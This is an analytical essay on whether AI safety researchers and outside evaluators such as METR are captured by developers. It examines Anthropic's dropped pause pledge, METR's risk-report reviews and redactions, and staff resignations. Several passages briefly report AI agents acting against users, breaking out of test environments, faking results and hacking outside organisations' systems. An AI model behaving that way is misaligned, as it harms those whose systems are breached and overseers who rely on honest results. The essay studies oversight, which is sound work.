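One reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. He replied that he supported the right kind of global ban but wanted to think more about the condition of public support, and that he might still sign. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, which shows that a job at a developer doesn't by itself stop people from signing. His hesitation is therefore weak evidence of pressure.

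Carlsmith wrote all this before he started at Anthropic, so it can't show how the job affected his views, but it does give readers a baseline. If he later put the risk at 2 per cent, or called Anthropic's plan adequate, they could ask what evidence had changed his mind and whether people outside the company also found it convincing.

### When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

How researchers react when a developer reverses its position is a clearer test of their independence than one person's career. Those who praised the old position for their own reasons should dislike the new one, unless they have learned something since, while those who mainly follow the company should find reasons to like both.

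ARC Evals and supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum had argued for policies like the one Anthropic adopted in 2023. But a footnote in that policy allowed an exception to the pledge to pause, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to let itself lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

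Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

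#### Karnofsky's change of argument

In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and promote this kind of policy. After joining, he pushed for the change for about a year and led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he says he had wanted to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals.

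The record from 2023 partly supports Karnofsky. In the introduction to the idea that he quotes, METR said a developer might keep going if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk. But METR expected the developer to exhaust the alternatives first, including intensive campaigning for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now says he would tone down the language about unacceptable and immediate danger.

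He thinks the original plan expected too much of safety tests. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects this "grey zone" to last a long time, and fears that a company which paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

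An outsider could learn the same lesson from the same experience. But the change also spared Anthropic a serious problem. Its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the expected security standards by then without pausing or doing something almost as costly. The evidence he cites, his loyalty to colleagues and family, and the company's commercial interest all favoured the change, so his case can't show which of them persuaded him.

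#### Responses from outside the company

Williams and Freund work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pledge. After studying the new version, they viewed it more favourably. They valued the risk reports and the list of goals, and preferred a company that admitted its limits to one that maintained a promise it wouldn't honour. They say they had already doubted Anthropic would ever pause.

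Both persuasion and capture could make people more favourable after closer study. Williams and Freund at least say what changed their minds, so readers can judge whether the new reports make up for the lost pledge. They also kept several objections. They say Anthropic still largely assesses its own work and could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They argue that if no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

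Williams and Freund report that some other people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments and complained that the company had let them think the pledge was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also says a common response was to agree reluctantly that the changes were necessary but feel sad about them. Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, which is outside the safety community, had understood the old policy in the plain sense. In the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, she describes it as a promise to stop building models if the company could no longer control them.

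Many safety researchers objected to the change, and even some who accepted it did so unhappily, which counts against the idea that they simply adopt whatever position Anthropic takes. Karnofsky, the employee who had led the change, was the most enthusiastic, while the two GovAI researchers accepted it with reservations. Capture would produce that pattern, but so would better information, since Karnofsky had spent more than a year trying to make the old policy work. Statements made before February 2026 could help to distinguish between these explanations. METR's 2023 text shows that some of the policy's designers had allowed for exceptions from the start, which makes their acceptance of one in 2026 less suspicious. Williams and Freund's earlier doubts would be stronger evidence against capture if they had published them while Anthropic was still promising to pause.

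## Whether researchers contradict developers when it costs them

Disagreement with a company is harder to reconcile with capture when it puts the speaker's money, job, access or friendships at risk. People with nothing to lose can criticise a company freely, even if they would fall silent as soon as their access or friendships were in danger. The risk should be judged by the loss the speaker expected at the time, even if the company later did nothing to them. Williams and Freund would have risked some of Anthropic's goodwill if they had published their doubts while the company was still promising to pause.

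Public disagreements with developers fall roughly into four levels of cost:

| Kind of disagreement | What the speaker risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism the company welcomes | Very little | The employees' letter of July 2026 asking for ways to slow AI development |
| Adverse findings published with the company's consent | Future access and goodwill | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
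| Public support for a law or demand the company opposes | Promotion, and the trust of managers and colleagues | The 2024 letter from developers' staff in favour of SB 1047 |
| Resignation or giving up shares | Salary, wealth and daily contact with friends | Daniel Kokotajlo leaving OpenAI, Jacob Coxon leaving Anthropic |

The same act can have far worse consequences for one person than for another. For example, a famous scientist near retirement can leave a developer more easily than a young engineer whose visa depends on the job.

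### Criticism that developers welcome

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. It soon had more than 1,100 signatures. By September it had more than 1,300, including those of senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees could sign it without contradicting their managers. Their signatures are good evidence that many of them worry about the pace of AI, but not of what they would do if their managers objected.

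Two of Anthropic's safety leaders went further in September, when Coxon resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

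In most industries, a manager who said such things about the company's main product shortly before it went public would be in serious trouble, but doing so seems to be much safer at Anthropic. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and Amodei published his own call for slower progress a few days later. Where leaders are also frightened, admitting to fear can even help an employee fit in. Hubinger and Marks would have risked more by telling the public not to trust a particular model that Anthropic was about to release.

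METR has also made demands that carried little risk for it. The Decoder reports that it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Developers may dislike that list, but Amodei also asked for outside evaluators in his September essay and recommended METR by name, and METR would gain access if the companies agreed.

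### METR's review of the February risk report

METR risked more when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests of whether the model could work on its own had become too easy for it, so the company based that claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

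The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent, so even if all 16 had ticked it, they might all have thought the chance was as high as 40 per cent.

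Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this missing response as a "no". METR suggested a more accurate summary, in which 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no direct answer.

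METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, rechecking only the high answers could distort the result. Suppose two of the five people who gave high answers and two of the 11 who gave low ones had misread the question. Five people would then actually hold the more worrying view, but rechecking only the high answers would correct just the first two mistakes and give a count of three.

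The form may have influenced people's answers. It described the survey as one of the main inputs into deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter well, because its experiments with programmers had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work.

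METR's broadest objection was to Anthropic's argument itself, which was only that the model couldn't fully automate research. METR said that if AI ran all the experiments and people merely chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers.

METR graded these objections as minor or significant, and none as "critical", its grade for problems serious enough to make it reject a key conclusion. Without outside evidence, such as the model's uneventful months of public use, METR would have asked for much more information and might then have graded some of the problems critical.

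METR told the public that Anthropic's argument didn't establish its conclusion, which a company could easily resent. But METR didn't overturn the conclusion, and its recommendations were easy to follow. It wanted a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1 per cent, as well as other measures of how fast AI research was moving. A finding that the model was dangerous would have harmed Anthropic far more.

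#### The terms of the review

METR worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication. METR sent the company a list of its disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. METR published both on 8 May, and Anthropic made no redactions.

The original version reviews the risk report as METR received it. The updated version allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, so it drops the complaint about the miscounted answer and a smaller one about wording. A company could use such an arrangement to hide its mistakes, but METR published both versions and recommended reading the original.

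An unused veto may still influence what a reviewer chooses to write. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never been published. METR said it wanted future agreements to give companies control only over redactions.

### What developers let METR see and publish

METR worked under several other agreements in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, it collected information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the danger of AI agents running inside those companies without permission. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

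Two further projects dealt with Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed what the company had written in August about models acting against their makers' intentions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

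| METR's work | What METR could see | What the developer could do | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of February risk report (May) | The report, further internal documents and answers to questions | Redact or veto | Redacted nothing |
| *Frontier Risk Report* (May) | The best internal models, their raw reasoning, and internal information from four developers | Redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not veto the report | Some removed details that METR judged unimportant to its conclusions |
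| Hugging Face investigation (August) | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts | Redact | Redacted nothing important beyond what the report notes |
| Review of misalignment section (October) | Anthropic's internal version of its risk report | Redact or veto | Redacted nothing, but prompted minor changes |
| Study of research speed (November) | Unreleased models' test scores, internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

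METR did not gain more freedom to publish when it got more access. It saw little in the October review and could publish everything it wrote. For the November study, Anthropic gave it far more information but then removed much of the evidence from the public version. The October review also came with a veto, five months after METR had said it hoped to move away from vetoes. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that they had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.

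#### What METR left out

The *Frontier Risk Report* is unusually frank about the effect of working with companies. Until a participating company approved the release of its information, it could have left the pilot without an announcement. Each company also saw a draft a week before publication but was not asked to approve it. METR admits that it rarely contested redactions, and that it dropped some unflattering claims because it could neither firmly defend them nor show that they mattered much to the overall assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies because, it says, its work depends on strong relationships with them. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

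This resembles the earlier example of the evaluator that softened its report to protect its access, although nobody had offered it anything. Unlike that evaluator, METR told its readers what it had done. Readers still lost something, because a developer may mind a general warning about the industry much less than a table showing that its safeguards are worse than its rivals', and such a table would be especially useful to customers and legislators.

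The August investigation was limited in a different way, by its remit. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* lists what lay outside their remit, including earlier episodes during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. They could therefore say a good deal about the agents' behavior but much less about the managers'. One critic complained online that OpenAI had insisted on restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

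Anthropic offered broader terms in September, after discovering a fourth case of a Claude model getting into an outside organisation's systems during testing. It engaged METR to investigate for an initial eight weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says METR's November study was separate from this investigation.

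#### The November findings

After about 11 weeks of work, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this and wouldn't have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thought AI itself was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assesses what Anthropic had told the public about this in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in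 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

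The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR's criticism was more serious than its complaints in May, because it suggested that Anthropic had given the public a more comfortable picture than its own staff had. METR published the criticism the same month Anthropic went public.

But Anthropic had reasons not to mind the main finding. Amodei had been arguing since September that AI was speeding up its own development and that the industry should slow down, and METR's figure supported his argument. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what had caused the acceleration would help competitors and show others how to go faster.

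McCandlish's argument is reasonable, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the danger METR was warning about. Still, METR itself complained that the public had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal". A reviewer's friendships and background matter more when she can show less evidence.

METR's staff still seem able to speak for themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She was describing the situation in the autumn, so she wasn't contradicting her colleagues' more cautious view of the July models, but she was blunter than they were.

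The companies under review had to agree to all of this work, but people other than a company's managers can also request a review. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. A reviewer appointed by the trust would have less reason to please the managers.

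### Employees who oppose their employer in public

An employee takes a larger risk when she supports a bill that her employer is lobbying against. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging California's governor to approve SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, so their current employees who signed were contradicting them on legislation that could cost the companies money.

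Signing the letter was much safer for Anthropic's staff, because Amodei had already given the amended bill cautious support. Former employees had no job to lose, although many presumably still had shares and friends at their old companies. A joint letter also protects its signers, since a company that punished dozens of employees at once would attract attention. The signatures of current staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI are therefore the letter's best evidence of independence, but they don't show that the same people would have spoken up alone.

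In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind staff signed an internal letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They challenged a source of revenue, which is riskier than asking the whole industry to be careful. But many people who worry about AI taking control don't object to military contracts, so the letter is weak evidence of whether safety researchers in particular are willing to confront a developer.

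#### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Kokotajlo left in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

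The news site Vox revealed the terms the next month. Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so. It also released former employees from the promise not to criticise OpenAI, unless the promise was mutual. This removed the threat to Kokotajlo's shares. He had refused before he could know this would happen, so his refusal belongs at the costly end of the scale even though he didn't lose the shares.

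These agreements make it hard to tell why few former employees criticised OpenAI before May 2024. They may have approved of the company or absorbed its outlook, but some may have kept quiet only because they had signed one. That would be material capture at most, because the agreement restricted what they said without changing what they thought.

#### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI developers in a public letter to give up agreements that bar staff from criticising them over risks. They also asked companies to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

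Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This suggests that they expected to suffer for signing and were willing to disagree with their employer only if it couldn't identify them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. He said he had nothing in particular to warn people about at his current or former employers, which probably made signing easier.

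Fear evidently kept the four at OpenAI from speaking under their own names but didn't change what they believed, as cultural capture would have. But four people are too few to show what most of their colleagues thought.

### Resignations and forfeited shares

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees there must stay six months before they own any of their shares, so he gave up all of his. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he says he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The company went public about two months later, and when he left, employees had good reason to expect a very high valuation.

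He did keep his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before, so he might have benefited from hurting a competitor, but he criticised both companies. He said that OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger and were "locked in a race to get there first". He worried that the pressure to race would eventually make Anthropic cut corners, but he also told Axios that he had not seen it compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals. Someone trying to damage the company as much as possible would probably have left that out.

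Coxon's case is limited evidence about safety researchers because he may never have worked in safety. Nolan describes Coxon's work at both companies as research into how to train AI models. Hubinger and Marks, who do work in safety, agreed with much of what he said but did not resign. They may stay because they think they can do more good inside the company, as Carlsmith did, or because they would lose more by leaving than Coxon, who had only four months to make friends there.

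At least one prominent safety researcher has left Anthropic in a protest of sorts. Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Müller (2026), in *The world is in peril*, calls him the company's head of AI safety and reports that he could not reconcile his work with his values. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products". He gave up his position and daily contact with his colleagues, but joined Anthropic the same month, where he had a similar job among people who agreed with him.

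The best-known earlier examples are from Google. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He was 75 and said that Google had behaved responsibly. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead the company's AI ethics research, had a much harder departure in December 2020. Managers wanted her to withdraw a paper on the harms of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and the company told her that it accepted her resignation, though she says it fired her.

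Gebru's is the clearest case here of an employer reacting badly to research that criticised its technology. She worked on present harms and belonged to a different community from most of the safety researchers in this debate. Hinton warned about catastrophe in general and left on good terms. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but these are consistent with developers tolerating warnings about the distant future more easily than criticism of what they sell today.

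Resignations can also make the remaining staff look more captured than they are. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 safety staff think the company is reckless. If ten of them resign, the critics fall from 20 per cent of the team to about 11 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The company then hears less disagreement, and an outsider who interviews the team will find more support for the company's strategy.

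### Whether disagreement stays within limits

METR publicly told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate and later that its public report was misleadingly mild. Employees backed a law their companies opposed, and Kokotajlo was willing to give up most of his family's wealth. Defenders can reasonably say that people under the developers' influence would not have behaved like this. If friendship and status usually silenced people, we would expect far fewer such cases.

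Critics can accept all of this and still argue that capture rarely makes anyone agree with everything. The reviewer in the earlier example, who valued being seen as level-headed, misjudged only the close calls. The faults in Anthropic's survey were obvious once METR had seen the form, but deciding that the remaining evidence justified the words "very low" took judgement. A reviewer with a slight bias might have criticised the survey and accepted the conclusion, as METR did, but so might an unbiased one. METR's case is stronger because part of its reasoning rested on months of public use, which outsiders could examine.

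The disagreements also tend to concern certain subjects. Developers have tolerated criticism of their methods, warnings about extinction and calls for the whole industry to slow down. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and its investigators at OpenAI could not examine how managers had responded to the attack. Its recommendations in May were about gathering better evidence, and none would have required Anthropic to stop training a model. This supports the critics' suspicion that researchers disagree within limits acceptable to developers.

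Most of the limits in these cases, though, came from contracts and the need for access. OpenAI threatened people's shares, Anthropic redacted evidence, and METR knowingly left out some claims to protect its working relationships. Kwak's theory predicts instead that overseers won't notice a limit because they no longer want to cross it. An organisation that can list its compromises has at least noticed those. This part of the record is therefore better evidence of material pressure than of cultural capture.

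It is also the easiest part to document. Coxon could tell a reporter exactly how long he had left before his shares vested, but no similar figure exists for the friends a reviewer expects to lose. Someone who decides not to raise an objection because it would spoil a friendship leaves no redaction, and she may not remember considering the objection.

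## Observations that would tell capture from convergence

Kwak concedes that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a particular outcome. Even bribery is hard to prove, because officials always have a respectable reason for what they did. A regulator who has absorbed an industry's outlook sincerely believes her reason, and there are always several possible explanations for how she came to believe it. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak says the hard part of writing his chapter was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology", meaning regulators deciding based on their own views about the world.

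Kwak keeps the idea anyway, partly because he thinks it goes against common sense to assume that only money and argument affect what officials believe. He also worries that a government which guards only against bribery will allow every other kind of influence by default. His third reason is that sophisticated interest groups are surely trying to achieve cultural capture, since they would benefit from it. That argument is weaker because it relies on motive. Carpenter and Moss quote a line from a P. D. James novel: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Kwak's reasons justify a small precaution, such as adding a reviewer from another field, but they don't justify telling a particular researcher that she is captured.

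Occasionally there is written evidence of capture. Kwak's *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) describes the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of Goldman Sachs over a mortgage deal called Abacus. James Kidney, a veteran lawyer at the agency, wanted to pursue senior executives, but several colleagues and the head of enforcement opposed him. The official who led the team on complex mortgage securities defended leniency in an email, saying that most defendants in such cases were "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak calls this email a smoking gun, though he admits he can't judge whether the agency would have won the broader case.

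The email is good evidence of sympathy, but some prosecutors sympathize with any first offender. The email would be much better evidence of cultural capture if the official had also written harshly about first offenders who were nothing like him. An investigator could make a similar comparison at an AI evaluator by reading its internal messages about two developers that had made the same mistake.

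### Carpenter's standard

Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argues that several generations of scholars have found that regulators' decisions match the industry's wishes, but that few have shown that capture is the reason. The industry and the public may want the same thing, or officials may have sound reasons to treat some firms differently. He wants scholars to make more cautious claims and to say exactly how the alleged capture worked.

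Carpenter and Moss discuss a 1992 observation by the economist W. Kip Viscusi that large American textile mills had stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with them. Viscusi presumed that the mills now liked the limits because new competitors would have to bear the same cost. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules might also have survived because American regulations are hard to change or because the public supported them. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. The same problem arises with AI models, because any verdict on a model will please somebody.

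To show capture, Carpenter and Moss require evidence of what the public interest is, of a shift away from it, and of the industry's intent. Critics of AI safety researchers can meet some of these requirements better than others.

The public interest looks like the hardest element to define. According to *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, scholars have failed to find an objective way to identify capture because the usual definition contains a value judgement. But critics could use the narrower standard, accepted by nearly everyone, that a reviewer should report every serious fault she finds and judge the same conduct the same way, whichever company is responsible. Her notes and published reviews could prove she had failed to do this, even if nobody ever learns how dangerous the model was.

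Critics can sometimes show a shift as well, because many safety researchers have published opinions for years and the publication dates are known. Critics can also show intent for some kinds of material pressure, since a company that redacts a review or threatens a former employee's shares has plainly acted on purpose, but they can hardly ever show it for friendships. Cultural capture of safety researchers will therefore probably remain unproven under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, which requires intent. Kwak's looser definition is easier to test because nobody has to show what the company intended.

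### Weighing one observation

An observation is evidence for capture only if it is more likely when the researcher is captured than when she isn't. The rule for updating is:

odds of capture afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the observation if she is captured ÷ probability if she is not)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a reviewer is captured. All the figures in this table are invented:

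| What the reviewer does | Probability if captured | Probability if not | Ratio | Outsider's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the developer's conclusion | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Keeps quiet about a serious fault she found | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| Reports the fault | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |

The reviewer's agreement with developers' safety claims barely changes the estimated probability that she was captured, because if those claims are usually true, a good reviewer will usually agree with them. Her silence changes the estimate much more, but someone who started at 10 per cent should still move only to about 31 per cent. Two honest people with different starting estimates could therefore see the same evidence and still disagree about whether she was probably captured.

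The outsider also needs evidence, perhaps from an early draft, that the reviewer had noticed the fault, since she may have missed it. If a contract barred her from discussing the fault, she would almost certainly keep quiet whether or not she was captured, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and her silence is almost no evidence of capture. If she kept quiet to protect a grant, she was captured by money, and her silence isn't evidence about the influence of her friends.

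Most of the disagreement will be about the percentages. A critic might say that an honest reviewer would hide a serious fault only 2 per cent of the time, which would raise the ratio from 4 to 20. A defender might say 30 per cent, because reviewers drop points for many innocent reasons. Neither can prove the other wrong, but both could write down their figures before anyone looks at the reviewer's drafts, so that they aren't tempted to choose figures to suit what is found there.

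### How a veto changes what the public sees

Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, four of which are adverse, and uses its veto to block two of those four. The public sees eight reviews, two of them adverse, so the adverse share falls from 40 to 25 per cent.

Now suppose that a more lenient group writes ten reviews for another developer, which blocks none of them, and that two are adverse. The strict group was twice as critical, but 25 per cent of its published reviews are adverse, compared with 20 per cent of the lenient group's. With so few reviews, nobody could tell those rates apart. A critic who counted published criticism might well accuse the strict reviewers of capture, when it was the company that had removed the criticism.

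Blocking reviews can do lasting damage. If the developer never again hires the two reviewers whose work it blocked, only two of the remaining eight will have been critical. The next set of reviews will probably be milder, even if the company blocks none of them and no reviewer has changed her mind.

A public list of reviews, with each entry made when the work begins, would solve part of the problem. Outsiders would know that two of the ten reviews were missing, and could work out that between two and four of the ten were adverse. METR's review of the February risk report effectively had this protection, but its four-developer pilot didn't.

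### What each explanation predicts

Cultural capture, material capture and convergence all predict that researchers will often agree with developers, but they differ in what they predict when a researcher changes jobs, a company changes its policy or a donor stops giving.

| Observation | Cultural capture | Material capture | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views after joining a developer | Drift towards colleagues' views as friendships form | Soften around the time of the job offer, and more as the shares gain value | Change only in response to evidence that the researcher can describe |
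| Views after leaving | Stay much the same while the friendships last | Harden once the shares are sold and no new job is in prospect | Stay the same unless new evidence appears |
| The developer reverses a policy | Researchers sincerely come round to the new policy | They defend it in public and doubt it in private | They divide according to the reasons they gave earlier |
| Two developers do the same thing | Gentler on the one where the researcher has friends | Gentler on the one that provides money or access | Equally harsh on both |
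| Someone hides the developer's name | Harsher on friends' work than when the name is visible | Harsher on a funder's work than when the name is visible | No change in how the researcher treats visible mistakes |
| A major donor withdraws | Little change | More criticism of the former donor and its employer | Fewer reviews, perhaps, but the same standards |

No single row separates all three explanations. Hiding the developer's name is a good way to distinguish convergence from capture of either kind, but it can't show whether friendships or money caused the leniency. A donor's withdrawal is better for telling those two apart, because it removes the money but leaves the friendships.

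Changes of view after joining a developer are the weakest evidence in the table. A new employee makes friends, receives shares and sees confidential test results in the same few months, so any of the three explanations could account for her becoming less worried. The table is also a simplification, because a researcher may hold one opinion for good reasons and have picked up another from her friends.

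Changes in a developer's prestige could provide one more test. Kwak told ProMarket that he suspected cultural capture had become a little less common since the financial crisis, because people in both Washington and Wall Street had seen finance as exciting and as the future before the crisis. If admiration makes safety researchers lenient, they should become stricter when a developer loses prestige for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a failed product. Under convergence, the failure should not change how they judge the company's safety tests.

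### Three feasible studies

Kwak doubted that anyone could run experiments on real regulatory decisions. A bank examiner can't inspect a bank without knowing which one it is. AI risk reports are easier to experiment on because they are written arguments and an organiser can remove names from them. The three studies below are possible designs with invented sample sizes, and nobody appears to have carried them out.

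#### Reviewing risk reports without the developer's name

The organisers would recruit 120 people who assess AI models for a living, half with friends at a particular developer and half without. Each would read four short risk reports from that developer, rewritten in a standard format. The organisers would insert five faults into each report, such as a survey that counts a missing answer as a "no". They would leave the developer's name on two reports, chosen at random, and remove it from the other two.

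Suppose reviewers with friends at the company find 60 per cent of the faults when they don't know whose report it is, but only 48 per cent when they do. Reviewers without friends there find 60 and 58 per cent, respectively. Knowing whose report it is lowers the share of faults found by 12 points in the first group and 2 in the second, and friendships might explain the 10-point difference. With 600 chances to find a fault in each of the four conditions, a difference of 10 points would probably not be due to luck, though a difference of two or three points could easily be.

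The main confounder is what reviewers already know about the developer. A reviewer with friends there may have learned that its staff are careful, which is a fair reason to believe an assurance she can't check, but not to overlook a mistake on the page. The organisers should therefore count the inserted faults that reviewers miss separately from the assurances they accept. If friendships affect only whether reviewers accept assurances, as the experiments on Swiss officers would suggest, the result would remain ambiguous until somebody checked how often the developer's earlier assurances had proved true.

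Experienced evaluators may also recognise a developer from its tests, so the organisers would have to ask each reader to guess who wrote the report. If most guessed correctly, the study would have failed to hide the developer's identity.

A small addition would help separate belief from social pressure. The organisers could tell half of the reviewers that the developer will read their signed comments, and promise the rest anonymity. If only the signed reviews are lenient, the reviewers know about the faults but fear that mentioning them would harm their friendships, access or job prospects. If the anonymous reviews are just as lenient, the reviewers have probably stopped noticing the faults, which is much closer to what Kwak describes.

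#### A survey of evaluators

Veltrop and de Haan's survey of Dutch financial supervisors could be adapted for AI evaluators. In one of six questions about identification, they asked whether supervisors say "we" rather than "they" when talking about the financial sector. Organisers of a new survey could replace "the financial sector" with the name of an AI developer and send the questions to everyone who reviews models at external evaluators and government institutes, perhaps 300 people. They should also ask how strongly respondents identify with their own employer, as Veltrop and de Haan did, because some people readily identify with any group.

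The Dutch survey didn't measure leniency. To measure it, the organisers could give each person a short, invented safety argument with a serious fault and ask whether the fault should delay a release. Different people would see the same argument under different developers' names. The organisers could then compare people who identify strongly with the named developer with people who have similar technical experience but don't identify with it.

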